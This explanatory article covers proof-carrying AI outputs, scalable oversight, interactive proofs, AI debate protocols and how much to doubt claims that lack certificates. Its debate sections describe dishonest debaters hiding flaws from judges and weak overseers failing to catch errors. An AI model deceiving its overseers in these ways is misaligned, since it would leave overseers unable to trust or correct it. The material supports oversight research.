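# Proof-carrying AI outputs and the treatment of true claims that cannot be certified

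## What certified and uncertified claims are

A proof-carrying output is an answer from an AI system that comes with a certificate, which a weaker party can check without trusting the system. The certificate can be a formal proof, a supporting quotation, or a cryptographic record of a computation. Many true claims have no certificate, or none that the person deciding whether to accept them can check. A supervisor who accepts only certified claims will reject these true claims, and this matters more as AI systems come to know things their supervisors do not.

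In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument step by step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean users rushed to check the proof with independent software. They could do this without trusting the AI or following the argument.

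A few months earlier, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, had asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, the system answered 7% and gave a page of reasons and 212 sources. Forecasting systems like this one are usually frontier models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run through a long scripted research process, so the same model can produce both a theorem and a forecast. A reader can check the sources and confirm, for instance, that a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant drop in infections. But no procedure that a doubtful reader would have to accept leads from the sources to 7%. A rival AI system gave 8.8% and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. These similar estimates are reassuring, but all three could share a mistake. Even the outcome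 in 2040 would not show whether 7% was right, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability.

If 7% is the right figure on the evidence, the forecast is as good a piece of work as the theorem, but it comes with much less to show that it is right. The figure could plausibly be right, given how AI systems have recently performed at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish AI agents from skilled human forecasters on a separate benchmark. Such a record is good evidence about the forecaster, and a sensible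 reader will use it, but it does not certify any particular forecast. Design advice is in the same position, because an engineer who follows an AI system's recommendation to split a database in two never sees how the undivided database would have performed.

### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

Computer science has standard terms for these situations. The prover makes a claim and tries to justify it. The verifier decides whether to accept the claim, and may be a person, a trained model or a fixed program. A verifier that is a fixed program is usually called a checker. The specification is the formal statement of what the certificate is supposed to establish. For Alpöge's proof, it is the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean.

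Completeness and soundness describe how well the arrangement works. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines them in the standard way. A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct output, and sound if no cheating prover can convince it of an incorrect one, except with small probability. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

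Whether a claim counts as certified depends on who is checking. A forty-page derivation may certify a result for a specialist with a free month and do nothing for the official who has to act on it by Friday. With the verifier fixed, there are four cases:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Certified** | The Riemann hypothesis with its Lean proof. The verifier accepts, rightly. | A contradiction that slips past a faulty checker. The verifier accepts, wrongly. |
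| **Uncertified** | A well-judged forecast. A verifier who insists on certificates rejects it, wrongly. | A paper with an unnoticed sign error. A verifier who insists on certificates rejects it, rightly. |

Cases in the top right cell are rare, but they do occur. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a bug in Lean, since fixed, let through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that amounted to a proof of a contradiction. The bottom left cell is false rejection, the refusal of a true claim.

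Rejecting every claim without a certificate protects a reader from uncertified false claims (the bottom right cell), but it also rejects uncertified true ones (the bottom left cell). In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. A reader who refused every paper without code would have avoided those three, but would also have refused nearly 400 others, and nobody yet knows how many of those are correct.

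The tradeoff between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones also appears inside a single review. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions an AI system about one claim, round by round. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it at the first failure, or if the rounds run out. Each extra check guards against accepting a false claim but gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the AI system may answer clumsily or the person may make a mistake.

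Suppose, for illustration, that each check passes a false claim half the time and fails a true one, through human error, one time in twenty, and that all the checks are independent. Five checks then accept about 3% of false claims and reject 23% of true ones. Ten checks accept 0.1% and reject 40%. Better checks can improve both figures, and Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which several small, easy checks meet error targets that one large, hard check misses with the same total effort. Adding more checks of the same quality improves soundness but reduces completeness. A verifier who follows this rule will also reject any claim that cannot be checked, even if it is true.

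### From untrusted code to untrusted answers

The idea of requiring an untrusted party to supply its own proof comes from work on operating systems in the 1990s. Programs sometimes need to run a small piece of their own code inside the core of the operating system, where a stray memory access can crash the whole machine. One example is a packet filter, which selects the network traffic that a program needs. Nothing guarantees that this code is safe. The operating system can interpret the code and check every step, which is slow, or require a signature from a trusted party, who may still have made a mistake.

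*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) offered another approach, called proof-carrying code, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gave the full technical account. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy that serves as the specification. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions under which each is safe, and what must hold when the code starts and finishes. The producer, who supplies the code, annotates each loop with a statement that stays true on every iteration. A mechanical procedure then computes one logical formula, the verification condition, from the code, the annotations and the policy. If this formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer must prove the formula and ship the proof with the code.

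The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the enclosed proof proves it, so a producer cannot pass off a proof about some other program. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. Once the check passes, the code runs at full speed. The consumer must trust only its own policy and a small proof checker. Necula chose a logic simple enough that a basic checker fit in a couple of pages of code.

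Checking a packet filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once, and the filters then ran faster than those built with the rival methods. Finding the proofs was harder. Necula used a very simple theorem prover and thought it unlikely that this kind of verification would scale to programs of realistic size. He put more hope in compilers that would build the proof as they translated the program. He also suggested that a producer could alter a program to make it provable, for example by inserting a run-time test before an array access. From the start, then, a safe program would be rejected if its author could neither find a proof nor change the program to make it provable. Even a packet filter with a perfect safety proof could pick out the wrong packets, because the safety policy did not cover which packets it selected.

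*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the scheme to AI. Nobody can determine a large neural network's reasons from its weights, but people can require the network to supply a proof that an action it recommends is safe, and can check that proof regardless of the network's motives. The argument depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, yet a 300-line Python verifier for the Metamath proof language can check any finished proof in time proportional to its size. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That is mathematically correct, but a verifier is a program and can have bugs, as Lean's did in July.

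They also openly accept false rejections. If no proof of safety exists, they expect a malicious AI to find the vulnerability, so they would have DNA synthesis machines and drones refuse to operate without a proof. This policy may well be wise for such equipment, because wrongly refusing an action usually does far less harm than a catastrophe. It is harder to apply to information. Refusing an unproved forecast prevents no accident, and the person who refuses it still has to make a decision with less information.

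More recent proposals extend the scheme from programs to any AI output. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) keeps the division of labour but replaces the logical proof with a short cryptographic one, which the verifier can check without re-running the computation or seeing all the private data behind it. The term "proof-carrying output" comes from *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026).

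### Proof assistants

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs as code. The tools that help to write a proof can be large and buggy without much harm, because every finished proof must pass the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it by the rules of the logic. This makes trust in a proof depend on the kernel, and after the bugs of 2026 Lean's developers spread that trust across more kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now ships with four additional ones. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking procedure never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under heavy human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. On eight processor threads, con-leche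 checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant to prove. Checking the proof with more kernels cannot establish this either. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends the strictest of its checks for both.

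### Scalable oversight

These questions belong to the wider field of scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on training AI models well with limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Proposed methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own answers; *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several more. Their use is still largely experimental, and according to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol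 in production.

These methods require checking an output to be easier than producing it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model in training that must decide, from hundreds of pages of company records, which laws the company has broken. The model answers only yes or no for each law. An expert could read all the records to check one answer, but that is far too much work for one piece of training feedback, and an overseer less able than the model might read everything and still not know. In their protocol, the verifier can return the prover to an earlier saved state and question it again, so the prover cannot fit its answers to earlier questions. They tested the protocol on computations that consult a judge, in this case a small image classifier, up to 67 million times. The verifier typically needed about 76 consultations to confirm the result. However, the protocol has a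 fixed overhead, and rerunning the computation was faster when it involved fewer than about seven million consultations.

An overseer who has no such shortcut must defer to the AI system, reject its answer, or settle on some degree of belief in between. People often argue about separate issues here as if they were one. Whether certificates work depends on soundness and specification, which determine how sure a verifier can be of the thing people care about when a check passes. Whether verifiers doubt uncertified claims too much is a separate question about belief. Discounting a claim means lowering belief in it because it has no certificate. This is often sensible, and it becomes excessive only when belief falls below what the evidence warrants. A missing proof should weigh heavily against a claim of a kind that normally comes with one, and hardly at all against a forecast.

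How much the doubt matters depends on what the verifier does next. A reader who dismisses the 7% loses nothing if no decision depends on it, while a philanthropist choosing where to put $500 million might lose a lot. Training that rewards a model only for answers its verifier can check may change which answers the model gives. Progress on one of these issues doesn't necessarily help with the others. Even if Lean's kernels were flawless, mathematicians could still judge the papers that came without code too harshly.

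## Theory of which true claims can be certified

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, describes precisely which true claims can be certified to which verifiers. A verifier who can question the prover can confirm far more than one who only reads a finished proof. Many of the limits on certification appear as soon as a claim depends on human judgement.

### Certificates that a verifier only reads

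The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. An example is the problem of whether any setting of a thousand true-or-false variables makes a formula built from them with AND, OR and NOT true. If some setting does, that setting is the certificate, and anyone can check it by plugging it in. If no setting does, nobody knows a general way to prove it with a short certificate. A prover could show that each of the 2^1000 settings fails, but that proof would be too long for any verifier to read.

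Particular claims that something does not exist can still have short proofs. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that there are no Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a pattern that number theorists expect. Mathematicians had sought a proof for decades. The model's proof was eight pages long. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Ben Green then cut it to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours.

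Nobody has proved that finding certificates is harder in general than checking them. This is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in November. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that finding a satisfying setting of a logical formula's variables takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's models proved it false in October, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A search that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to be practical, but there is now somewhat less theoretical reason to assume that a missing certificate was too hard to find.

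### Questioning the prover

In the mid-1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff redefined proof. Under their definition, given in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), the verifier may toss coins, ask the prover a series of questions, and accept a small risk of error. Completeness means that an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and soundness means that a dishonest prover, however powerful, succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the exchange makes both error probabilities as small as desired. The verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to each answer before learning the next question.

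IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs of this kind, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In December 1989 Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same, IP = PSPACE. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is a problem in PSPACE. A sufficiently powerful prover could therefore demonstrate such a win to a verifier running on an ordinary laptop, even though the full winning strategy would be far too long to write down. Interactive proofs can also show that a formula has no satisfying setting.

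The theorem also implies that a single prover cannot certify anything outside PSPACE to a polynomial-time verifier. *Lecture Notes 22* explains why in the easier half of the proof, which shows that polynomial memory is enough to work back through the tree of all possible conversations and compute the best prover's chance of success.

### The sum-check protocol

Shamir's proof relies on a protocol called sum-check, which lets a verifier confirm the total of a very long sum without adding it up. For example, suppose g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and the prover claims that the values of g, over all combinations of 0 and 1 for x₁ and x₂, add up to 4. Arithmetic is modulo 11, so only remainders after division by 11 count. The claim is true, since the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

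In round one the prover sums g over x₂, leaving x₁ as a variable, which gives 4x₁. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 4, then picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5. At 5 the polynomial equals 20, which is 9 modulo 11, so the prover must now defend the smaller claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 9 modulo 11. In round two the prover sends g with x₁ fixed at 5, which is 5 + 10x₂. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 modulo 11, then picks another random number, say 3, where the polynomial equals 35, which is 2 modulo 11. Finally, the verifier computes g(5, 3) itself and accepts because the result is also 2 modulo 11.

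The table sets this beside a run in which the prover falsely claims a total of 6.

| | Honest prover, claiming 4 | Cheating prover, claiming 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial sent in round one | 4x₁ | 6x₁ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed | 0 + 6 = 6, as claimed |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 20, or 9 | 30, or 8 |
| Polynomial sent in round two | 5 + 10x₂ | 5 + 9x₂ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20, or 9 | 5 + 14 = 19, or 8 |
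| Value at the challenge 3 | 35, or 2 | 32, or 10 |
| The verifier's own g(5, 3) | 2: accept | 2: reject |

The cheating prover passes every check except the last. To support a false total, it must send a polynomial that differs from the true one, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 11 possible challenges. Here 6x₁ and 4x₁ agree only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The prover has at most a 1 in 11 chance of this in each of the two rounds, so the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 2/11, or about 18%. In general, the bound is the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the modulus. It is negligible with a 128-bit modulus, which is a common choice.

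With two variables, the verifier could just as easily add up the four values. With 40 variables there are about a trillion values, but the verifier still needs only 40 short rounds and one evaluation of g. The same method works for logical formulas, which can be rewritten as polynomials by replacing "x AND y" with x·y and "NOT x" with 1 − x. The sum then counts the settings of the variables that make the formula true. If the modulus is larger than the number of settings, a total of zero certifies that no setting makes the formula true, a kind of fact that had no general short certificate in NP.

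According to MIT, the prover in Shamir's protocol may need exponentially more time to prove a computation's result than the computation itself takes. Later protocols, called doubly efficient, keep the honest prover's work polynomial and the verifier's work much smaller still, at least for computations that split into many parallel parts.

### What a second prover adds

Sum-check ends with the verifier computing g(5, 3), although 5 and 3 are not truth values. This is easy when g is a formula, but not when the computation includes steps such as asking a lawyer whether a clause is ambiguous, because a lawyer can't assess a clause whose encoding contains values like 5 and 3. Complexity theorists model such a step as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out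 that IP = PSPACE becomes false when computations may query an oracle. This is a serious gap because much of what people want from AI systems involves judgement of this kind.

In theory, adding an opponent lets a judge settle claims that are too hard to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, with training that rewards whichever debater a human judge favours. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Debates like this can settle any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. They still work when the judge is a black box,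 because the last dispute is always a question the judge can answer directly.

The 2018 result allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and a human judges that step alone. The number of human judgements therefore doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

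They also allow for people disagreeing. In one of their examples, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The protocol requires that small shifts in the raters' opinions cannot add up to a large shift in the final answer. The more sensitive the answer is to those opinions, the more judgements the protocol needs.

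In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit of s logical operations can compute the answer, a judge can settle the debate by reading only log₂(s) + 3 bits of it. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits, less than five characters of plain text. This version of the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

These savings depend on Bob. If he is too weak to find Alice's error, or has no incentive to point it out, the judge sees an unchallenged argument, just as if Alice had been right. In sum-check, the verifier's own random choices protect it, whatever anyone else does. Debate needs two systems of equal ability, a proper incentive to compete, and one debater who tells the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would produce honesty, because lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but they said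 that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. A dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument whose flaw is too hard to locate, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a protocol meant to prevent this.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds the conditions that training must come close to the equilibrium the theory describes and that human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough. Mistakes that many judges share are harder to deal with than random ones, which are manageable. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists such systematic error as a major problem and describes every debate protocol to date as insufficient in some way.

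### Doing without the second prover

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) examines whether one prover could be enough after all, even when a computation consults a black box. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that one prover is not enough for computations in general. Suppose the output is whether an even or odd number of people, out of a million, answered yes to some question. One misreported answer changes the result, so a verifier who does not trust the prover has to check every answer.

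Chen and colleagues found two conditions under which a single prover is enough. One is robustness, which means the output must stay the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later without being caught. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run on the recorded answers, produces the claimed output. Finally, the verifier picks some entries at random and asks the real black box, such as a human expert, those questions.

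If the output can tolerate up to 1% wrong answers, the verifier checks 200 entries, whether the record holds ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 13%. With 1,000 checks, it falls to at most about 1 in 23,000. If no more than 1% are wrong, they cannot change the output, so the verifier can safely miss them.

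The alternative condition is that a polynomial of low degree describes the black box's answers. The verifier then needs to query the black box only once, at a random point, for much the same reason that sum-check works. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but the verifier needs a trustworthy way to evaluate the polynomial at points that match no entry in the database. This condition therefore suits structured data much better than human opinion.

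Both protocols are secure only against cheating provers with limited computing power, since a prover with unlimited power could break the cryptography. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues also give protocols that withstand unlimited provers, but these require more work from the verifier. They have not yet run experiments, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an answer that depends on a single mistake means little. For tasks that are not robust, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer.

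This doesn't help with every task. The paper's opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If a contract has 10,000 passages and one is bad, 200 random checks will miss it 98% of the time. Asking five people about each passage makes each verdict more reliable, but changing three of the 50,000 answers can still reverse the overall result. Spot checks work well when errors have to be common to do harm. When one error is enough, someone has to search for it, and debate gives that job to the second prover.

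Chen and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the verifier can describe the computation and lacks only the time or skill to carry it out. An overseer who does not know how the task should be done cannot describe the computation. Chen and colleagues list this case as an open problem, and it may be the most important one for systems far more capable than their overseers.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

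All the protocols so far start from a claim that some computation could settle. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply his argument to AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They use three definitions:

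- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on a mistake.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. If a system is accurate and people trust it, those people can solve some problem, with a short proof, that the system cannot.

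Suppose an AI system A has to decide whether a program G always finishes. G takes as input a program P and a record of A at work. It checks whether the record is a genuine run of A that ends in the verdict "P always finishes". If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's result.

Suppose that A is accurate. Then G always finishes, because it either stops at once or runs a program that A has correctly judged to finish. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that G always finishes. But A itself must abstain on this claim. If A judged that G always finishes, somebody could give G the record of that verdict, with G itself as the program P. G would then have to return something different from its own result, which is impossible, so G would never finish and A's verdict would be false.

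Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through very large networks. The problem remains even if the system only has to be approximately right. Suppose A gives probabilities, each of which must be within 0.25 of the true one. If A always halts, there is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains.

The theorem constrains today's AI systems less than its title suggests, because a single false claim makes a system inaccurate in this sense. The model that wrote OpenAI's October papers made a sign error, so the theorem places no limit on it. The theorem applies more naturally to a system that releases only claims with a Lean proof. Such a system is accurate if Lean is sound, and many mathematicians trust Lean. The proof behind the con-leche kernel already shows the theorem's effect, since it has to assume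 that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The human in the theorem also probably reasons no better than the machine. The human proof assumes that A is accurate, and A could prove the same conditional statement, that G always finishes if A is accurate. But A cannot answer "yes" without making that answer false. People who answer "yes" trust that A is accurate, and if it is not, their proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they separate their result from the older arguments of Lucas and Penrose that no machine could match the human mind.

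They also acknowledge that the theorem concerns worst cases, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. G is an artificial program built around the system that has to judge it, and a new system trained to handle G would have its own G. A similar case might arise in practice if a coding agent had to verify software that calls the same agent. The theorem establishes that accurate, trusted systems must leave some true claims unconfirmed, but apart from cases like this, it gives no reason to think that these are common among the claims people care about.

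### Why a true claim may lack a certificate

Some true claims cannot be certified because no proof exists in the system the checker uses. This reason, which comes from Gödel, is the most absolute and probably the rarest. A verifier can overcome it by accepting another axiom, such as the consistency of the old system, but must then trust that axiom without proof. The stronger system also has unprovable truths of its own.

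Far more often, a proof exists but takes too much work to find, to write in a form a machine can check, or to read. That is the most likely reason any correct papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code. Cheaper and better AI should make proofs easier to find and write out, but not always easier to read. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised the possibility that very powerful systems will do computations that are quick for them but leave no record short enough for a person to check.

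Other claims, such as "this contract is fair" or "the company should split its database", have no formal statement that defines what would count as a proof. A team can write a specification that captures part of such a claim, for example that no clause in the contract contradicts another, and certify that part. Debate can cover more of the claim by using human judgement in place of a formal definition, but its result can be no more reliable than that judgement.

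A claim may also rest on evidence that the verifier cannot see. Irving and colleagues give the simple example of two debaters who cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. The same holds for a nurse's impression of a patient, or for an AI system's sense, drawn from millions of documents it cannot reproduce, of how often a certain kind of plan fails. A proof can confirm that a computer processed a thermometer reading correctly, but not that the thermometer was in the right room.

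Several of these reasons can apply at once. The 7% forecast for respiratory infections lacks a formal statement, and it probably also draws on more than its listed sources. More resources for proofs would do little for this forecast, but might be enough to certify a mathematics paper. UK AISI notes that current theorems about debate guarantee nothing when no perfect answer exists, so the debate could output anything. It proposes looking for a weaker guarantee, of honesty instead of correctness. A certificate could then show that 7% was the system's real best guess, but not that the guess was good.

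## Theory of how much to doubt an uncertified claim

A missing certificate counts against a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have had one if it were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into a number. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, as the verifier judges it before learning whether it has a certificate. Let c be the chance that a true claim gets a certificate, and f the chance that a false one does. A claim is both true and uncertified with probability p(1 − c), and both false and uncertified with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). After seeing no certificate, the verifier should therefore believe the claim with probability

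p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true (p = 0.8), and no false claim ever gets a certificate (f = 0). If 45% of the true claims have certificates (c = 0.45), then 440 true claims and all 200 false ones lack them. Belief in an uncertified claim should therefore fall from 0.8 to 440/640, or about 0.69. If c = 0.95, only 40 true claims lack certificates, alongside the same 200 false ones, and belief should fall to about 0.17.

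| Chance that a true claim gets a certificate (c) | Warranted belief without one, if p = 0.8 | Warranted belief without one, if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer discounts an uncertified claim too much when their belief in it falls below the probability this formula gives. If p = 0.8, giving every uncertified claim a probability of 0.5 is too sceptical when c = 0.45 and far too trusting when c = 0.95. Some loss of trust is correct, but the right amount can't be known without estimating p, c and f. An experiment in which people trust answers less when they come without proofs therefore does not, on its own, show that people discount too much. For the forecast about respiratory infections, c is close to zero, so belief should stay where it was.

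The value 0.45 roughly matches the share of OpenAI's October papers that came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Both figures cover true and false papers together, so c is somewhat higher if some of the papers are wrong. It is also uncertain whether f is zero. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and in November Xena reported that the tests that AI-written Lean code needs had still not been done systematically. If one false claim in ten got a certificate, belief in the uncertified claims would rise slightly, to 0.71, while belief in the certified ones would fall from 1 to 0.95. If false claims got certificates as often as true ones, a missing certificate would not change belief in a claim.

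### When to act on an uncertified claim

Whether to accept a claim also depends on what is at stake. Let G be the gain from accepting a true claim and L the loss from accepting a false one, both compared with rejecting it. A verifier who believes the claim is true with probability b gains bG − (1 − b)L on average by accepting it. Accepting is therefore better than rejecting when b is greater than L/(L + G).

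At a belief of 0.69, the verifier should accept if L, the loss from accepting a false claim, is less than 2.2 times G, the gain from accepting a true one. The 2.2 is the ratio of 440 true claims to 200 false ones. At 0.17, it should accept only if G is more than five times L. A mathematician looking for ideas may lose an afternoon to a false lemma but gain a theorem from a true one, so even 0.17 could be enough. A pharmacist deciding whether an unusual dose is safe should refuse at 0.69, and probably at 0.95 too. The pharmacist may still believe the claim exactly as much as the evidence supports, so the refusal is not excessive discounting, which concerns belief.

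The verifier can often run a better check before deciding. A check that always gave the right answer would be worth the smaller of bG and (1 − b)L, because it would save the verifier from either missing a truth or accepting a falsehood. For a given G and L, this value is largest when belief is exactly at the threshold. A claim that the verifier would accept or reject by a wide margin is rarely worth much effort to check.

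### Claims that differ in how easily they can be certified

An average value of c can mislead when a collection covers several subjects. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims are in a field of mathematics that Lean's libraries cover well, where 80% of true claims get a certificate. The other half are in a field whose basic theory nobody has yet written in Lean, where 10% of true claims do. The average is still 0.45, but the probability that an uncertified claim is true is 0.44 in the first field (80 true claims against 100 false) and 0.78 in the second (360 against 100). A verifier who applies 0.69 to both trusts uncertified claims too much in the first field and too little in the second.

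*One note in three* (2026) examined notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from medical consultations. A model alleged 5,898 errors that it rated important, and a panel of AI reviewers, told to refute any allegation they defensibly could, upheld about 10%. The panel upheld 32.2% of alleged errors in doses and other measured values, but only 6.1% of alleged omissions and 4.5% of allegations that the note recorded a plan or possibility as definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to use judgement to decide whether a note should have mentioned something.

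Alleged omissions may also have been false more often, so these percentages do not measure c directly. Two clinicians reviewed 13 of the refused allegations, all of which the panel had rated important, and judged every one to be a real error. But they also endorsed 32 of the 33 upheld allegations mixed in with them, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything flagged. A physician separately reviewed eight refused allegations of omission and found that none had been wrongly refused.

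The audit gives clearer evidence that c depends on the verifier's standard. On a sample of 1,295 allegations, one model upheld 9.3% when told to refute them and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A stricter standard keeps out more false claims, but it also makes failing the standard weaker evidence that a claim is false. A verifier who applies a very strict standard and then treats every claim that fails it as probably false counts the strictness twice, once in rejecting the claim and again in doubting it.

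### Why silence can be bad news

The formula treats c as fixed, but the party making the claim often chooses whether to show its evidence. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s in models called disclosure games. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyers know that the seller knows. Anyone can count the apples after the sale, so the seller may be vague about the number but cannot lie about it.

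If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Vagueness lowers the price, so the seller states the exact number. Economists call this unravelling, because the best sellers speak first, the best of those remaining then have a reason to speak too, and so on down to the worst.

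Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. The scepticism is accurate because it causes this disclosure. In terms of the formula, a true claim always gets a certificate, so c = 1 and belief in a claim without one should be zero.

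The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom pointed this out but did not explore the case where the buyer cannot tell. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing future earnings. One of his answers was that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that he has none.

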